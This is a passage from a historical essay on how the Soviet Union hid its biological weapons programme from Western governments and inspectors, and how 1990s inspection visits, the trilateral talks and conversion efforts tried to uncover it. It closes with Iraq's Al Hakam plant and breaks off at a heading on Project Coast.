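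## What Soviet internal papers show

Most of the Soviet government papers on the programme that outsiders have read come from the files of Vitaly Katayev, a rocket designer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974. By the late 1980s he was a deputy to Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry. He took notes at meetings on arms control and kept copies of documents. Historians can use his papers to compare what Soviet leaders told the West with what they told each other.

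### One official's files

Katayev gave half of his collection to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and the American journalist David Hoffman arranged for the other half to leave Russia, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009). In *The Dead Hand* (2011), Hoffman says the full collection has more than 10,000 pages. He has described the papers as unsystematic and sometimes fragmentary, and some are only drafts.

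*Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, the archivist's catalogue (Porfirenko, 2007), lists only a handful of folders on biological weapons, most of them among papers on the chemical weapons talks. Katayev chose which papers to save, and he had helped keep the programme secret.

Other records may no longer exist. According to a Russian note in the Meselson Archive, the KGB said that officials had destroyed all documents on the Sverdlovsk outbreak under a government decision of 4 December 1990, a month before the first foreign visit to Biopreparat. Some must have survived, because the government later used KGB records to list the victims.

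### The plan to destroy the stocks

The Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986, according to Leitenberg's lecture slides for the University of Maryland (2013), which draw on Katayev's papers. Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and the leadership expected foreigners to visit Soviet sites soon, so it set a timetable for destroying the biological weapons and the equipment for filling them. Even in secret papers, officials called the subject "Special Problems".

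The timetable allowed 18 months for the destruction, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat kept getting extensions. Leitenberg thinks the work did not start until late 1989. The Politburo meant to keep the rest of the programme, including its advanced research. The plan would have removed the evidence that was hardest to explain and left the country able to make more weapons.

Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, was still promoting biological weapons in July 1989. According to Katayev's notes of a Politburo commission that month, Kalinin put the cost at 2,000 dollars for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and one for biological, presumably for the same effect. His audience already knew about the programme, and he was trying to convince them that it was worth keeping.

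### The argument over Sverdlovsk

After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Soviet officials expected awkward questions. They had already faced some about Sverdlovsk. A State Department cable from May 1989, held in the Meselson Archive, notes that Moscow had corrected its earlier information about the location of the military site there, and proposes asking further questions.

On 19 December 1989 an official drafted a note on the causes of the outbreak. Hoffman (2010) summarises it with seven other papers from the collection in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Senior officials had discussed what to say and decided to go on blaming natural causes, but the drafter hinted that the military compound might have been involved. Officials were still repeating the meat story ten years after the deaths, though they did not necessarily believe it.

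On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution that proposed a small change to the official story. Soviet diplomats would tell the West that the accident was under investigation and offer to exchange some information with the United States. By calling it an accident, they would have conceded more than the official story did, though not enough to amount to a confession.

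The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange of information would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims never to have had biological weapons. An exchange could contradict those claims only if there was something to find, so Yazov was in effect using earlier denials as a reason to continue the deception.

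Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, gave way the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", which the officials struck out. Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. He had disclosed it to other senior Soviet officials, and no foreigner had seen the draft.

The Foreign Ministry handled foreign complaints and had some interest in settling them, but it did not control the information and lost the argument within a week.

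### The protest of May 1990

President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, met at Malta in early December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection, but Bush did not mention biological weapons. The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large, secret Soviet programme. Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress dates the protest to mid-March, but his slides give May, and the notes of the meeting with Bessmertnykh support May.

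The next day, Zaikov sent Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a three-page letter describing the programme, which Gorbachev had requested. According to the University of Maryland slides, Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". Gorbachev therefore had a written statement from a Politburo colleague that the military had developed a dozen biological weapons by ten years after the treaty banning them came into force.

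The letter was also misleading. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, including to their president. Leitenberg also found disinformation in it, along with the old claim that the United States was doing the same thing. Zaikov may have believed this claim, but it also gave Gorbachev an excuse not to act.

On the same day, Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, were among those who signed a note on how Shevardnadze should handle his coming talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. Officials who guarded the secret therefore helped to write the foreign minister's instructions. The Politburo approved the instructions on 16 May, according to the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990).

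Biopreparat, the organisation accused in the protest, drafted the formal reply with the Military-Industrial Commission. Alibek took the draft to Karpov, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

### Shevardnadze's assurance to Baker

On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a monastery town that also had one of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes. Baker handed him a paper on the weapons programme in the back of the limousine, with only two interpreters present. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze two days earlier. If it had reached him, this answer was at best evasive.

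Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. At the end of that month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to prepare Shevardnadze's answer for his next meeting with Baker, in Irkutsk on 1 August. The draft, the Meselson Archive's *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), already contained the central claim, "We have no biological weapons," and denied that any current Soviet activity breached the treaty.

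The final text, the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, kept both statements. The claim about activity was false, because research continued and the leadership expected production to continue until mid-1991. The claim about weapons may have been closer to the truth by then, since the military had begun destroying its stocks.

The officials made the final version more reassuring than the draft. They added that the political leadership had taken "special decisions" and had instructed the authorities to ensure strict compliance. This may have alluded to the real order to destroy the stocks, but a listener unaware of that order would have taken it as proof of good faith. They also added an offer of joint work on defence against biological weapons.

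Some of Shevardnadze's offers had value. He said Americans could visit any biological site named in Baker's paper, and American scientists could work at these sites that same year. He also mentioned a planned law making it a crime to breach the treaty. The drafters evidently thought the civilian cover would survive a visit, or that they would have time to prepare for one.

Shevardnadze came close to admitting the lie in his memoirs. He wrote that Baker might have had doubts about his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

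His assurance had no value as evidence, because he would have given Baker the same answer if there had been no programme, if his colleagues had deceived him, or if he knew the truth and had orders to hide it. He was one of the Soviet leaders most committed to better relations with Washington, and his own ministry had asked for more openness in January. But his wish for good relations also gave him a reason to lie, since admitting to fifteen years of cheating could have ruined them. The offer of visits was much more useful to Baker, because the Americans could test it.

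### How much Gorbachev knew

Gorbachev gave several different answers when asked about the programme. He told Margaret Thatcher on 8 June 1990, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." When Baker told him in March 1991 that the programme was colossal, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. At other times he promised to find out, denied having any such weapons, or said he had heard that the Americans had them. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze.

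Leitenberg concludes from the papers that Gorbachev certainly knew the programme existed and was illegal. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before 15 May 1990 unclear. The denials all came after Zaikov's letter, so this disagreement does not affect them. Gorbachev led the Politburo when it discussed destroying the stocks in 1986, so he had very probably known for years.

It is less clear how much detail Gorbachev knew. According to the University of Maryland slides, only Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov knew "everything". But according to the same slides, Gorbachev was gullible, the KGB controlled his information and the Defence Ministry lied to him. He cannot have known everything if his officials were deceiving him. More likely, no part of the subject was closed to him, but he depended on the other three for what he learned, so they could mislead him about how far the military had carried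 out its orders, what the research was for and what the Americans were doing.

Gorbachev's failure to stop the programme is puzzling, because he forced the same generals to accept deep cuts in missiles and tanks. Leitenberg attributes this mainly to Gorbachev's political weakness. From 1990 Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, Baltic demands for independence, food shortages and the rise of Boris Yeltsin, and he had turned to the KGB and the army for support. Britain and the United States did not want to weaken him further.

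This explains the period after the protest fairly well, but not the three years before it, when Gorbachev was stronger and the military was already missing its deadlines. Hoffman lists other possibilities. Gorbachev may have given nuclear weapons priority, wanted something in reserve against American missile defences, or been unable to reconcile an admission with his image as a reformer. No paper records his reasons. Inspections also made it hard for the generals to fake the missile cuts, whereas Gorbachev had to rely on their reports about biological weapons.

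The secrecy of the talks gave Gorbachev room to end the programme without humiliation, but it also let him deny the programme to Bush and Thatcher without having to defend the denial in public. When a member of parliament asked in January 1993 to see the correspondence with Moscow, the British minister Douglas Hogg replied that the exchanges were confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them, as Hansard (1993) records.

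### Yeltsin's admission and the return of the denials

Yeltsin had less reason to protect the Soviet story, since he could blame the Soviet Union. Late in 1991 a Russian deputy wrote to him about the Sverdlovsk deaths. In the Meselson Archive's *A Deputy's Request*, the deputy assumes Yeltsin already knew that a leak of bacteriological weapons had killed 70 people.

Early in 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted that there had been an offensive programme. He also privately told the British and American governments that Soviet leaders had lied to them. On 11 April he issued a decree ending the programme. According to The Spectator (1993), Russia then gave the United Nations a declaration that named research sites at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo and claimed that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree. In September Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation in a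 joint statement with Britain and the United States.

These admissions established that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, something no Soviet leader had conceded. But Russia did not explain what the weapons were for, and Leitenberg wrote in 2013 that it had still not provided an adequate summary of the past programme, which the treaty's system of declarations requires.

Yeltsin also left the programme's managers in place. Kalinin and General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who headed the 15th Directorate, had advised him to continue the work. He promised to dismiss both, along with two others, but never did. One of the others, Anatoly Kuntsevich, headed the commission Yeltsin had set up to deal with the matter.

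Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin was either never serious about complying or wholly incompetent. American officials said until 1995 that he wanted to comply. Yeltsin complained that his subordinates were stonewalling him, which may well have been true, but he had appointed some of them and kept the rest.

Officials resumed their denials before Yeltsin left office. In March 1998 Yevstigneyev, still a senior officer in the military's biological defence branch, gave an interview that Izvestiya published as *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth* (1998). Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again described the whole Soviet programme as defensive, and some still blame tainted meat for Sverdlovsk, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. They were contradicting Yeltsin as well as foreign governments.

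In February 2012 Putin published an article listing "genetic" weapons among the new types that Russia should develop. Leitenberg points out that the treaty would ban them and that Putin never clarified the remark. This single mention is poor evidence that a programme exists. But in testimony published in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014), Leitenberg said he presumed that the three closed military institutes were still doing offensive work, though he could not be sure.

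## What visitors found on the ground

In January 1991 a team of 15 people from Britain and the United States made the first foreign inspection of Biopreparat's institutes, visiting four of them. Pasechnik had told both governments what to look for, and Soviet officials had 15 months after his defection to prepare. By early 1994 British and American teams had returned to two of the four institutes and seen three more nominally civilian sites.

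David Kelly, then head of microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, took part in every visit on both sides. He described them in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group that studies how treaty compliance is checked. The teams reported only to the British and American governments, and their reports were still secret when he wrote, so his chapter is the main public record. Christopher Davis, who led the British group in 1991, and Kanatjan Alibek, who hosted part of that tour, have described some of the same events.

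### How the hosts prepared

Gorbachev offered the visits in 1990 without conditions. Officials then had to agree on the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site, what visitors could record, and which vaccinations they needed. According to Kelly, the Soviet side used the delay caused by these negotiations to clean up the institutes and prepare their cover stories.

The visitors saw four research institutes and no production plant. Kelly and Alibek disagree about who picked the sites. Kelly writes that they were chosen because Pasechnik had known them well. Alibek writes that the Foreign Ministry left the choice to the organisations concerned, the Defence Ministry refused to open anything, and Biopreparat's managers looked for institutes they could sacrifice. They avoided Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk, where large industrial fermenters would have given them away. Kelly and Alibek may both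 be right, because the two sides had to agree on a list and the managers expected the foreigners to demand Pasechnik's old institute.

The hosts were also under an ambiguous order. In the spring of 1990 Alibek drafted a decree to end Biopreparat's offensive work. The Kremlin returned it on 5 May with an added paragraph that required Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for further production. Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, was untroubled and said, "With this paper, everyone gets to do what he wants to do."

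An inspector arriving in 1991 could have found real signs both that the programme was closing and that it was continuing. Alibek ordered Stepnogorsk to destroy its explosive test chamber, and the director asked whether Alibek had been drinking. Alibek also oversaw the conversion of some of the largest buildings at Vector, the virus institute in Siberia. Meanwhile, a colleague authorised new railcars for mobile production plants, and Vector went ahead with a new building for growing dangerous viruses.

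### Four institutes in two weeks

Alibek escorted the team to the first two institutes. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institute directors were to stock up on vodka and cognac. At the Institute of Immunology near Chekhov, south of Moscow, the director talked about his research for most of the first morning and then served a large lunch, which left a few hours for the inspection. Alibek says the institute did mainly theoretical and defensive work and had no suspicious microbes on hand. Davis told Frontline he noticed guns on the wall of a guardroom by the entrance.

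At Obolensk, where Biopreparat did much of its research on bacteria, the director told the visitors they could go anywhere, but warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. Kelly says the hosts used this rule to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols, the fine airborne particles that can carry microbes. The rule existed, but Alibek admits it was unnecessary that week because he had just ordered staff to disinfect the whole site.

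Davis asked to see a large building he had marked on a map. It contained a dark room with a heavy steel chamber, and his hosts said the light did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, a Soviet scientist grabbed it and would not let go, apparently because he took it for a secret sampling device. Davis eventually got his light and saw deep dents in the chamber's steel inner door. The hosts said workmen had made them with hammers because the door had not fitted properly.

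Alibek tells almost the same story from the Soviet side. He met members of the team again in 1998, so they may have compared memories, but Kelly also mentions a struggle over access to an explosive chamber at Obolensk. Alibek adds that the guide had forgotten his script, which was to say that the staff did set off explosives there, but only to learn how to protect soldiers from airborne germs. That would have been a much better answer, because the BWC allows protective research and nothing in the chamber could have disproved it.

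At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff told the visitors they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The Soviet Union had international permission to keep smallpox virus at an institute in Moscow, but not in Siberia. Davis recalls that his group had to wait in a room for an hour or more while the hosts telephoned for instructions. Kelly says the officials could not properly explain why the virus was there, or why the institute had been studying viruses of the smallpox family in an aerosol chamber.

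Vector also had a computer model of how aerosols drift over countryside and towns. The hosts presented it as a way to track pollution from chimneys. Davis accepted that it could do this, but was sure it had been built for weapons.

The last stop was Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. The hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. According to Kelly, they also misrepresented the institute's work on plague. Alibek had believed that the staff had already removed all evidence of weapons research, but perhaps they removed only what they could not explain and left the machines they had a cover story for.

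No single piece of equipment proved much. A false story about a mill shows that the hosts had something to hide, but not what they had used the mill for. The visitors could not examine documents and had to argue for every sample. According to Davis, they could not film, and the hosts took any photographs. Their best evidence was that they kept finding the same kinds of chamber where Pasechnik had said they would be, and that experts found the hosts' explanations absurd. Russia conceded the main point in 1992. The Spectator reported that its declaration to the United Nations named three of the four places as sites of the offensive research.

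### Soviet inspectors in America

By late 1990 Soviet negotiators were asking for visits in return. In December 1991 their team, accompanied by a few British observers, toured four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons. Fort Detrick in Maryland still had equipment for small-scale production and some half-dismantled aerosol chambers. At Dugway in Utah the open-air test grids still worked, and the Americans had recently used them for defensive trials connected with the Gulf War. The fourth site belonged to a Pennsylvania contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces.

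The Soviet side announced that the United States had kept its old programme in reserve. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match the Western charges. The claim was wrong but had some basis, because the Soviet visitors had seen a working test range and surviving production equipment. They drew the same kind of conclusion from these that Western visitors had drawn at Obolensk.

The two cases differed mainly in how the hosts behaved. Davis told Frontline that the Americans described their former programme in more detail than even some British and American officials had heard. He thinks this persuaded part of the delegation. He assumes that others in Moscow then warned Yeltsin that the Americans could restart production within months, which he calls nonsense. The Americans' openness also gave the inspectors who weren't persuaded more equipment to cite as evidence.

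### The promise of unrestricted access

After Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed formal terms for visits in a joint statement in September 1992. The statement, reprinted in full in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), opened any non-military biological site in Russia to visits at any time. Visitors would have "unrestricted access" and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. For military sites, the governments agreed only to set up a working group.

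American officials were hopeful. One told reporters that the Russians had admitted to hiding illegal military research inside civilian laboratories, but doubted that the Russians at the talks knew everything that had happened over twenty years (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*).

The first test came in November 1992, when Yeltsin's government held an inquiry into the Leningrad institute and invited British and American observers. Senior Russian academics made up the commission, but Kelly says the observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work. The observers were frustrated by what they saw of that work and by how superficial the inquiry was.

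The promise of unrestricted access was subject to the need to protect "proprietary information". By May 1993 negotiators had turned this phrase into detailed rules that limited recordings and samples. They also introduced managed access, which lets a host shield some rooms, records or equipment from visitors. This can work when an honest host finds another way to answer the visitors' questions. But the Russian hosts often gave explanations that nobody believed, so each covered object looked like further concealment. Kelly concluded that managed access failed because it needs a high level of cooperation, and that abusing it creates new suspicion.

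The notice rules did not help much either. A visiting team had to announce its destination 24 hours ahead and hand over a formal list of its concerns. It sometimes gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit because travel in Russia was difficult. The Russian sites were state-owned and had clearly been prepared for inspection in any case. The visits can hardly have been a surprise, since the same few places had worried Western governments for years.

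The worst dispute was over what counted as one site, because each round of visits covered four. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the visitors, and Russian officials denied that the institute at Pokrov had any connection with a related one. The officials insisted on defining a site by its legal status rather than its fence or function, so a team could inspect a neighbouring organisation only by giving up one of its other visits. A legal separation could therefore keep inspectors out of the military sections that Biopreparat had hidden inside civilian plants.

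### Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk again

The teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Pokrov was officially an institute of veterinary virology, and Berdsk and Omutninsk were chemical plants. At these three sites the visitors found evidence of biological activity dating from after the treaty came into force. Kelly mentions aerosol test chambers, large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, and space for weapon-filling lines. Some rooms also had much stricter containment than their current work required.

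This was stronger evidence than anything from 1991, because a civilian factory has little reason to protect its fermenters from bombs, whereas a veterinary institute may well need sealed laboratories. However, the visitors saw only space for filling lines, not the lines themselves. They probably needed help to recognise what the space was for, and by then they could consult Alibek, who had worked at both Berdsk and Omutninsk.

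On the second trip to Obolensk, just before a summit between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton, the team was instead looking for signs that the institute had changed. Staff there destroyed or dismantled some equipment, and parts of Berdsk and Omutninsk were converted to other uses. Kelly could not say how much of this the visits had caused. Russian science was running out of money, and he thought Obolensk had turned to civilian work for economic reasons.

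The British public heard very little about any of this. In April 1994 a minister told Parliament that experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia since the 1992 agreement, including those visited in the Leningrad inquiry (Hansard, 1994). Five years later another minister declined to name the Russian sites, citing the commercial confidences of third parties (Hansard, 1999). His refusal helped Berdsk and Omutninsk keep the privacy of ordinary businesses.

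### Pfizer and the return visits

Russian teams visited three American sites in February and early March 1994 and one British site later in March. Two of the American sites, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built the Vigo plant during the Second World War to produce anthrax and fill weapons with it. Its equipment was plainly from the 1940s and had been falling apart for decades, but nobody had wanted to pay to demolish it. The third American site was a government laboratory for animal diseases at Plum Island, New York.

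Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to harm the company. But they alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he lists the industry's hostility among the reasons the United States rejected a verification protocol for the BWC in 2001.

The British visit went better. Managed access worked at Evans Medical in Liverpool because the company had an innocent explanation and was prepared to give it. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine from another supplier for British troops in the Gulf War, and had since stopped. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry helped the company plan what it would show. Kelly says that the company gave the Russians the access they asked for and demonstrated that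 it had never done anything the treaty forbids.

Experience with the chemical weapons treaty also suggests that companies could have coped with inspections. In September 2000 a Pentagon official, Susan Koch, told a congressional hearing that the Defense Department had hosted 270 inspections and monitoring shifts under that treaty since 1997. As far as the department knew, none had disclosed anything sensitive, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Supporting them had cost about $26 million up to mid-1999. The drug industry's trade association declined to testify.

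However, those inspections were at military sites, where the owner was used to guarding secrets and the government covered the cost. Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that a single microbe can hold the blueprint for a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Pfizer's fear was therefore reasonable, if probably exaggerated. It was also awkward for Western governments, because Biopreparat was making the same argument. Davis complained that his Russian hosts would call the work commercial and then refuse to show it on grounds of commercial secrecy. Any rule strong enough to protect Pfizer would also have helped Biopreparat keep inspectors from seeing the work at Omutninsk.

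### How the talks ended

After the 1994 visits the three governments concentrated on the military institutes, which no foreigner had entered. At a meeting in London in April they discussed "Rules of the Road" for future inspections, including a limit of two days per visit, a narrow definition of each site and objectives that both sides had to approve beforehand. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. The Russians offered nothing in return until that autumn, when they gave a presentation in Moscow that fell far short of what their visitors had expected.

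David Franz, an American army scientist at the Moscow talks, later described them to the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011). While the diplomats argued over the number of inspectors and what a host could cover up, they sent Franz and a Russian colonel next door to settle a disputed passage because it was "only science". The two men finished in about twenty minutes. Franz came to think that the Western side had pushed too hard for confessions, and that involving more scientists and working on a shared problem would have achieved more.

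He may be right about the atmosphere, but the two colonels could agree quickly because their passage did not address the main dispute. Russian commanders did not want foreigners in their institutes, and no scientist on either side had the authority to change that political decision.

The principals met once more, in October 1995, and added to the list of unsolved problems. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state and received no reply. By then the United States had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed, and it let the process lapse, although Russia had done the most to obstruct it.

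### Kelly's verdict

Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed the Western assessment that the Soviet Union broke the treaty after 1975, but had not produced a "smoking gun". A filled weapon, a production record or a sample of a weapons strain might have been one. The hosts had removed, withheld or argued over these things, so the visitors' failure to obtain them is only weak evidence that the Soviet Union complied.

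Kelly's confidence came only partly from the visits. The teams also used satellite pictures and information from Pasechnik and, later, Alibek to choose where to go and interpret what they saw. Pasechnik had described particular institutes and equipment, so the visits could have proved him wrong, even though a visitor who expects a weapons laboratory will tend to see one. Kelly says that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account at every site they covered and justified trusting him about the rest. An inspector without such informants would have seen the same mills and chambers but would have had far less reason to reject the story about salt.

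The visits never established whether Russia was complying with the treaty in the 1990s. Kelly wrote that by 2002 Western experts disagreed about whether Russia's programme was still running, dormant or beyond revival. He warned that politics and outside intelligence tend to influence how technical evidence is interpreted when the host country has not given a full account.

He therefore thought inspectors should begin with such an account, preferably in writing, and check it against what they saw. Russia's declaration to the United Nations was too brief for this. He also regretted accepting strict reciprocity, which had let Moscow turn an investigation of its own conduct into an exchange of accusations, though he conceded that it had also kept the visits going. Tougher negotiators might have resisted it, but it is hard to see what they could have threatened, since neither government wanted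 to weaken Gorbachev or Yeltsin.

Kelly never saw the military institutes. He considered Biopreparat to be at the edge of the Soviet programme, supplying those institutes with respectability, expertise and technology, so even a perfect inspection of these sites would have missed a large part of the programme.

### Stepnogorsk

Alibek's colleagues deliberately did not offer visitors access to the Stepnogorsk plant in 1991. The plant was in Kazakhstan, and after the Soviet collapse it belonged to the Kazakh government, which had not built it. The trilateral talks had failed to resolve the problem of access to sites in former Soviet republics outside Russia. Kazakhstan resolved it for its own territory by inviting the Americans in.

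The Stepnogorsk plant could make 300 tons of anthrax a year, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk*. The figure may come from Alibek, who once ran the plant and whose estimates American agencies thought too high. Hoffman describes it as a reserve plant, prepared to make anthrax by the ton if Moscow ordered it.

An American team inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995 and confirmed that it was inactive. Soviet officials had reportedly moved important equipment to Russia by then, so even a willing host could not show everything. In October 2001, six years after that inspection and nine years after the plant closed, another American team found live anthrax spores in a pipe while preparing the plant for decommissioning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern*. The team could find them because it was free to examine the pipework, whereas the visitors to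 Russia had to bargain over samples.

The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Andy Weber, an American official who worked on securing weapons materials across the former Soviet Union, says in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium* that the programme gave Americans a reason to be on site, and that this access gave them better information than spying or any other source. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that Uzbekistan made a similar agreement in October 2001, letting the United States help dismantle former Soviet sites and destroy any germs left on an island used for field tests, in return for up to 6 million dollars.

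These governments had little to lose by cooperating, because they had no generals with careers to protect and no old denials to defend. They also wanted American money and goodwill. Their cooperation shows how much inspectors can learn from a willing host, but offers little guidance on how to get similar cooperation from a state that is hiding its own programme.

### Paying for civilian work

Western governments also paid for the former weapons institutes to take up civilian work, partly to keep the scientists there from selling their skills abroad. In Russia they did this mainly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which funded the scientists' peaceful research. American scientists working with the National Academies visited Obolensk and Vector for scientific discussions and met Biopreparat's managers.

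Conversion was difficult even where everyone wanted it. The United States and its partner firms put 5.8 million dollars into a joint venture to make civilian products at Stepnogorsk, but it failed because of poor management and a lack of infrastructure, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*. By March 1996 the American and Kazakh governments were discussing how to dismantle the military equipment instead. They signed a further agreement on biological risks in December 2004, and NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* puts the American assistance at 35 million dollars. In Russia, Davis said, Biopreparat struggled to meet Western standards for making medicines, and some of its staff had gone six months without pay.

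Through these projects, foreigners could see that particular scientists had civilian jobs and that particular buildings had changed their use. An institute that could not pay its staff was unlikely to be running a weapons programme on the old scale. Kelly thought the contacts had built some confidence that Russia was changing direction, but he found that they rarely revealed anything about the past and could not prove that Russia was now obeying the treaty.

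The Soviet Union had kept capacity in civilian factories to make weapons if the country mobilised, so foreigners could not conclude that a plant had changed just because it made civilian products under a Western grant. They would also have needed to know whether anyone still had a plan to switch it to weapons. Many of the people most likely to know were still in charge. Kelly noted in 2002 that senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work remained in their posts, and he took this as a reason to doubt that the Russian government meant to end the programme.

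## Other hidden programmes and false alarms

Biopreparat's civilian cover survived for about fifteen years, and Iraq and South Africa also hid real weapons programmes behind civilian organisations. But governments have at times been too suspicious. The United States accused Soviet-backed forces of spraying toxins in South-East Asia, a charge that was almost certainly wrong. It bombed a medicine factory in Sudan but never proved its case against the factory, and it wrongly announced that it had found germ factories on Iraqi trailers.

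### Al Hakam and the chicken feed

Iraq's first attempt at biological weapons began in 1974, at an institute that officially belonged to the Ministry of Higher Education. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's weapons programmes by UN inspectors, the security services really controlled the institute and an army major chaired it. It achieved little, and in 1979 the government closed it and jailed some of the staff for exaggerating their results.

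Iraq resumed the work in the 1980s and built Al Hakam, a plant south-west of Baghdad, in 1988 to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. Davis notes that the builders finished quickly by using equipment from nominally civilian sites, such as vaccine plants. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, so, unlike the Soviet Union, it was not yet a full party when it made the weapons.

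After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up any biological weapons, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq declared no biological sites that spring, and in August it admitted only to laboratory research at a site separate from its weapons sites. Iraq later said its staff had spent the summer clearing evidence from the weapons sites before the first biological inspectors arrived, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

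The Iraqis told inspectors that Al Hakam made single-cell protein (a yeast product for chicken feed) and a bacterium that kills crop pests. By then this was partly true, because they had started using the weapons equipment to make both products. The samples they showed were professionally made, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era of Threat*.

In 1991 and 1992 UNSCOM noted that some of Iraq's civilian plants had dual-use equipment, but it found no conclusive evidence against them. In 1994 one of its inspection teams reported that Al Hakam could not make weapons, which infuriated UNSCOM's biological analysts, according to a former official's account in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. The team also cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that Iraq later admitted using to make botulinum toxin.

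Several features of the plant made it hard to believe that it produced chicken feed, though they didn't prove what it had made. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* quotes Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, as saying that most producers of single-cell protein scoff at fermenters under 100,000 litres. Al Hakam's were far smaller. UN findings reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Al Hakam / Al Hakum* include expensive air filters on an animal house and a false certificate saying that an imported fermenter was for a different site. Iraq could not produce a single public announcement of the plant, which it called one of the world's largest of its kind. Iraq did have answers for some of this, and said the filters were there to stop animal diseases from spreading.

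Trade records provided much stronger evidence. In autumn 1994, according to the British Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried to draw up a "material balance" of the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. Growth media are the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Laboratories use them up, so an honest owner should be able to show roughly where they went. Information from former suppliers showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more growth media than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used.

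UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and in July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk. In August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected. Iraq then handed over documents and declared that it had loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors had already exposed the production, but his defection led Iraq to reveal much of what it had done with the agents. In 1996 Iraqi workers demolished the whole plant under UNSCOM's supervision.

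The inspectors never settled how much agent Iraq had made. Iraq said it had destroyed everything in 1991, which was largely true, but it lied about the details. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Bulk BW Agents* that staff had dumped anthrax within sight of a presidential palace and were afraid to let the regime find out. Because they hid the disposal, the UN could not accept Iraq's account of having disarmed.

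### Project Coast

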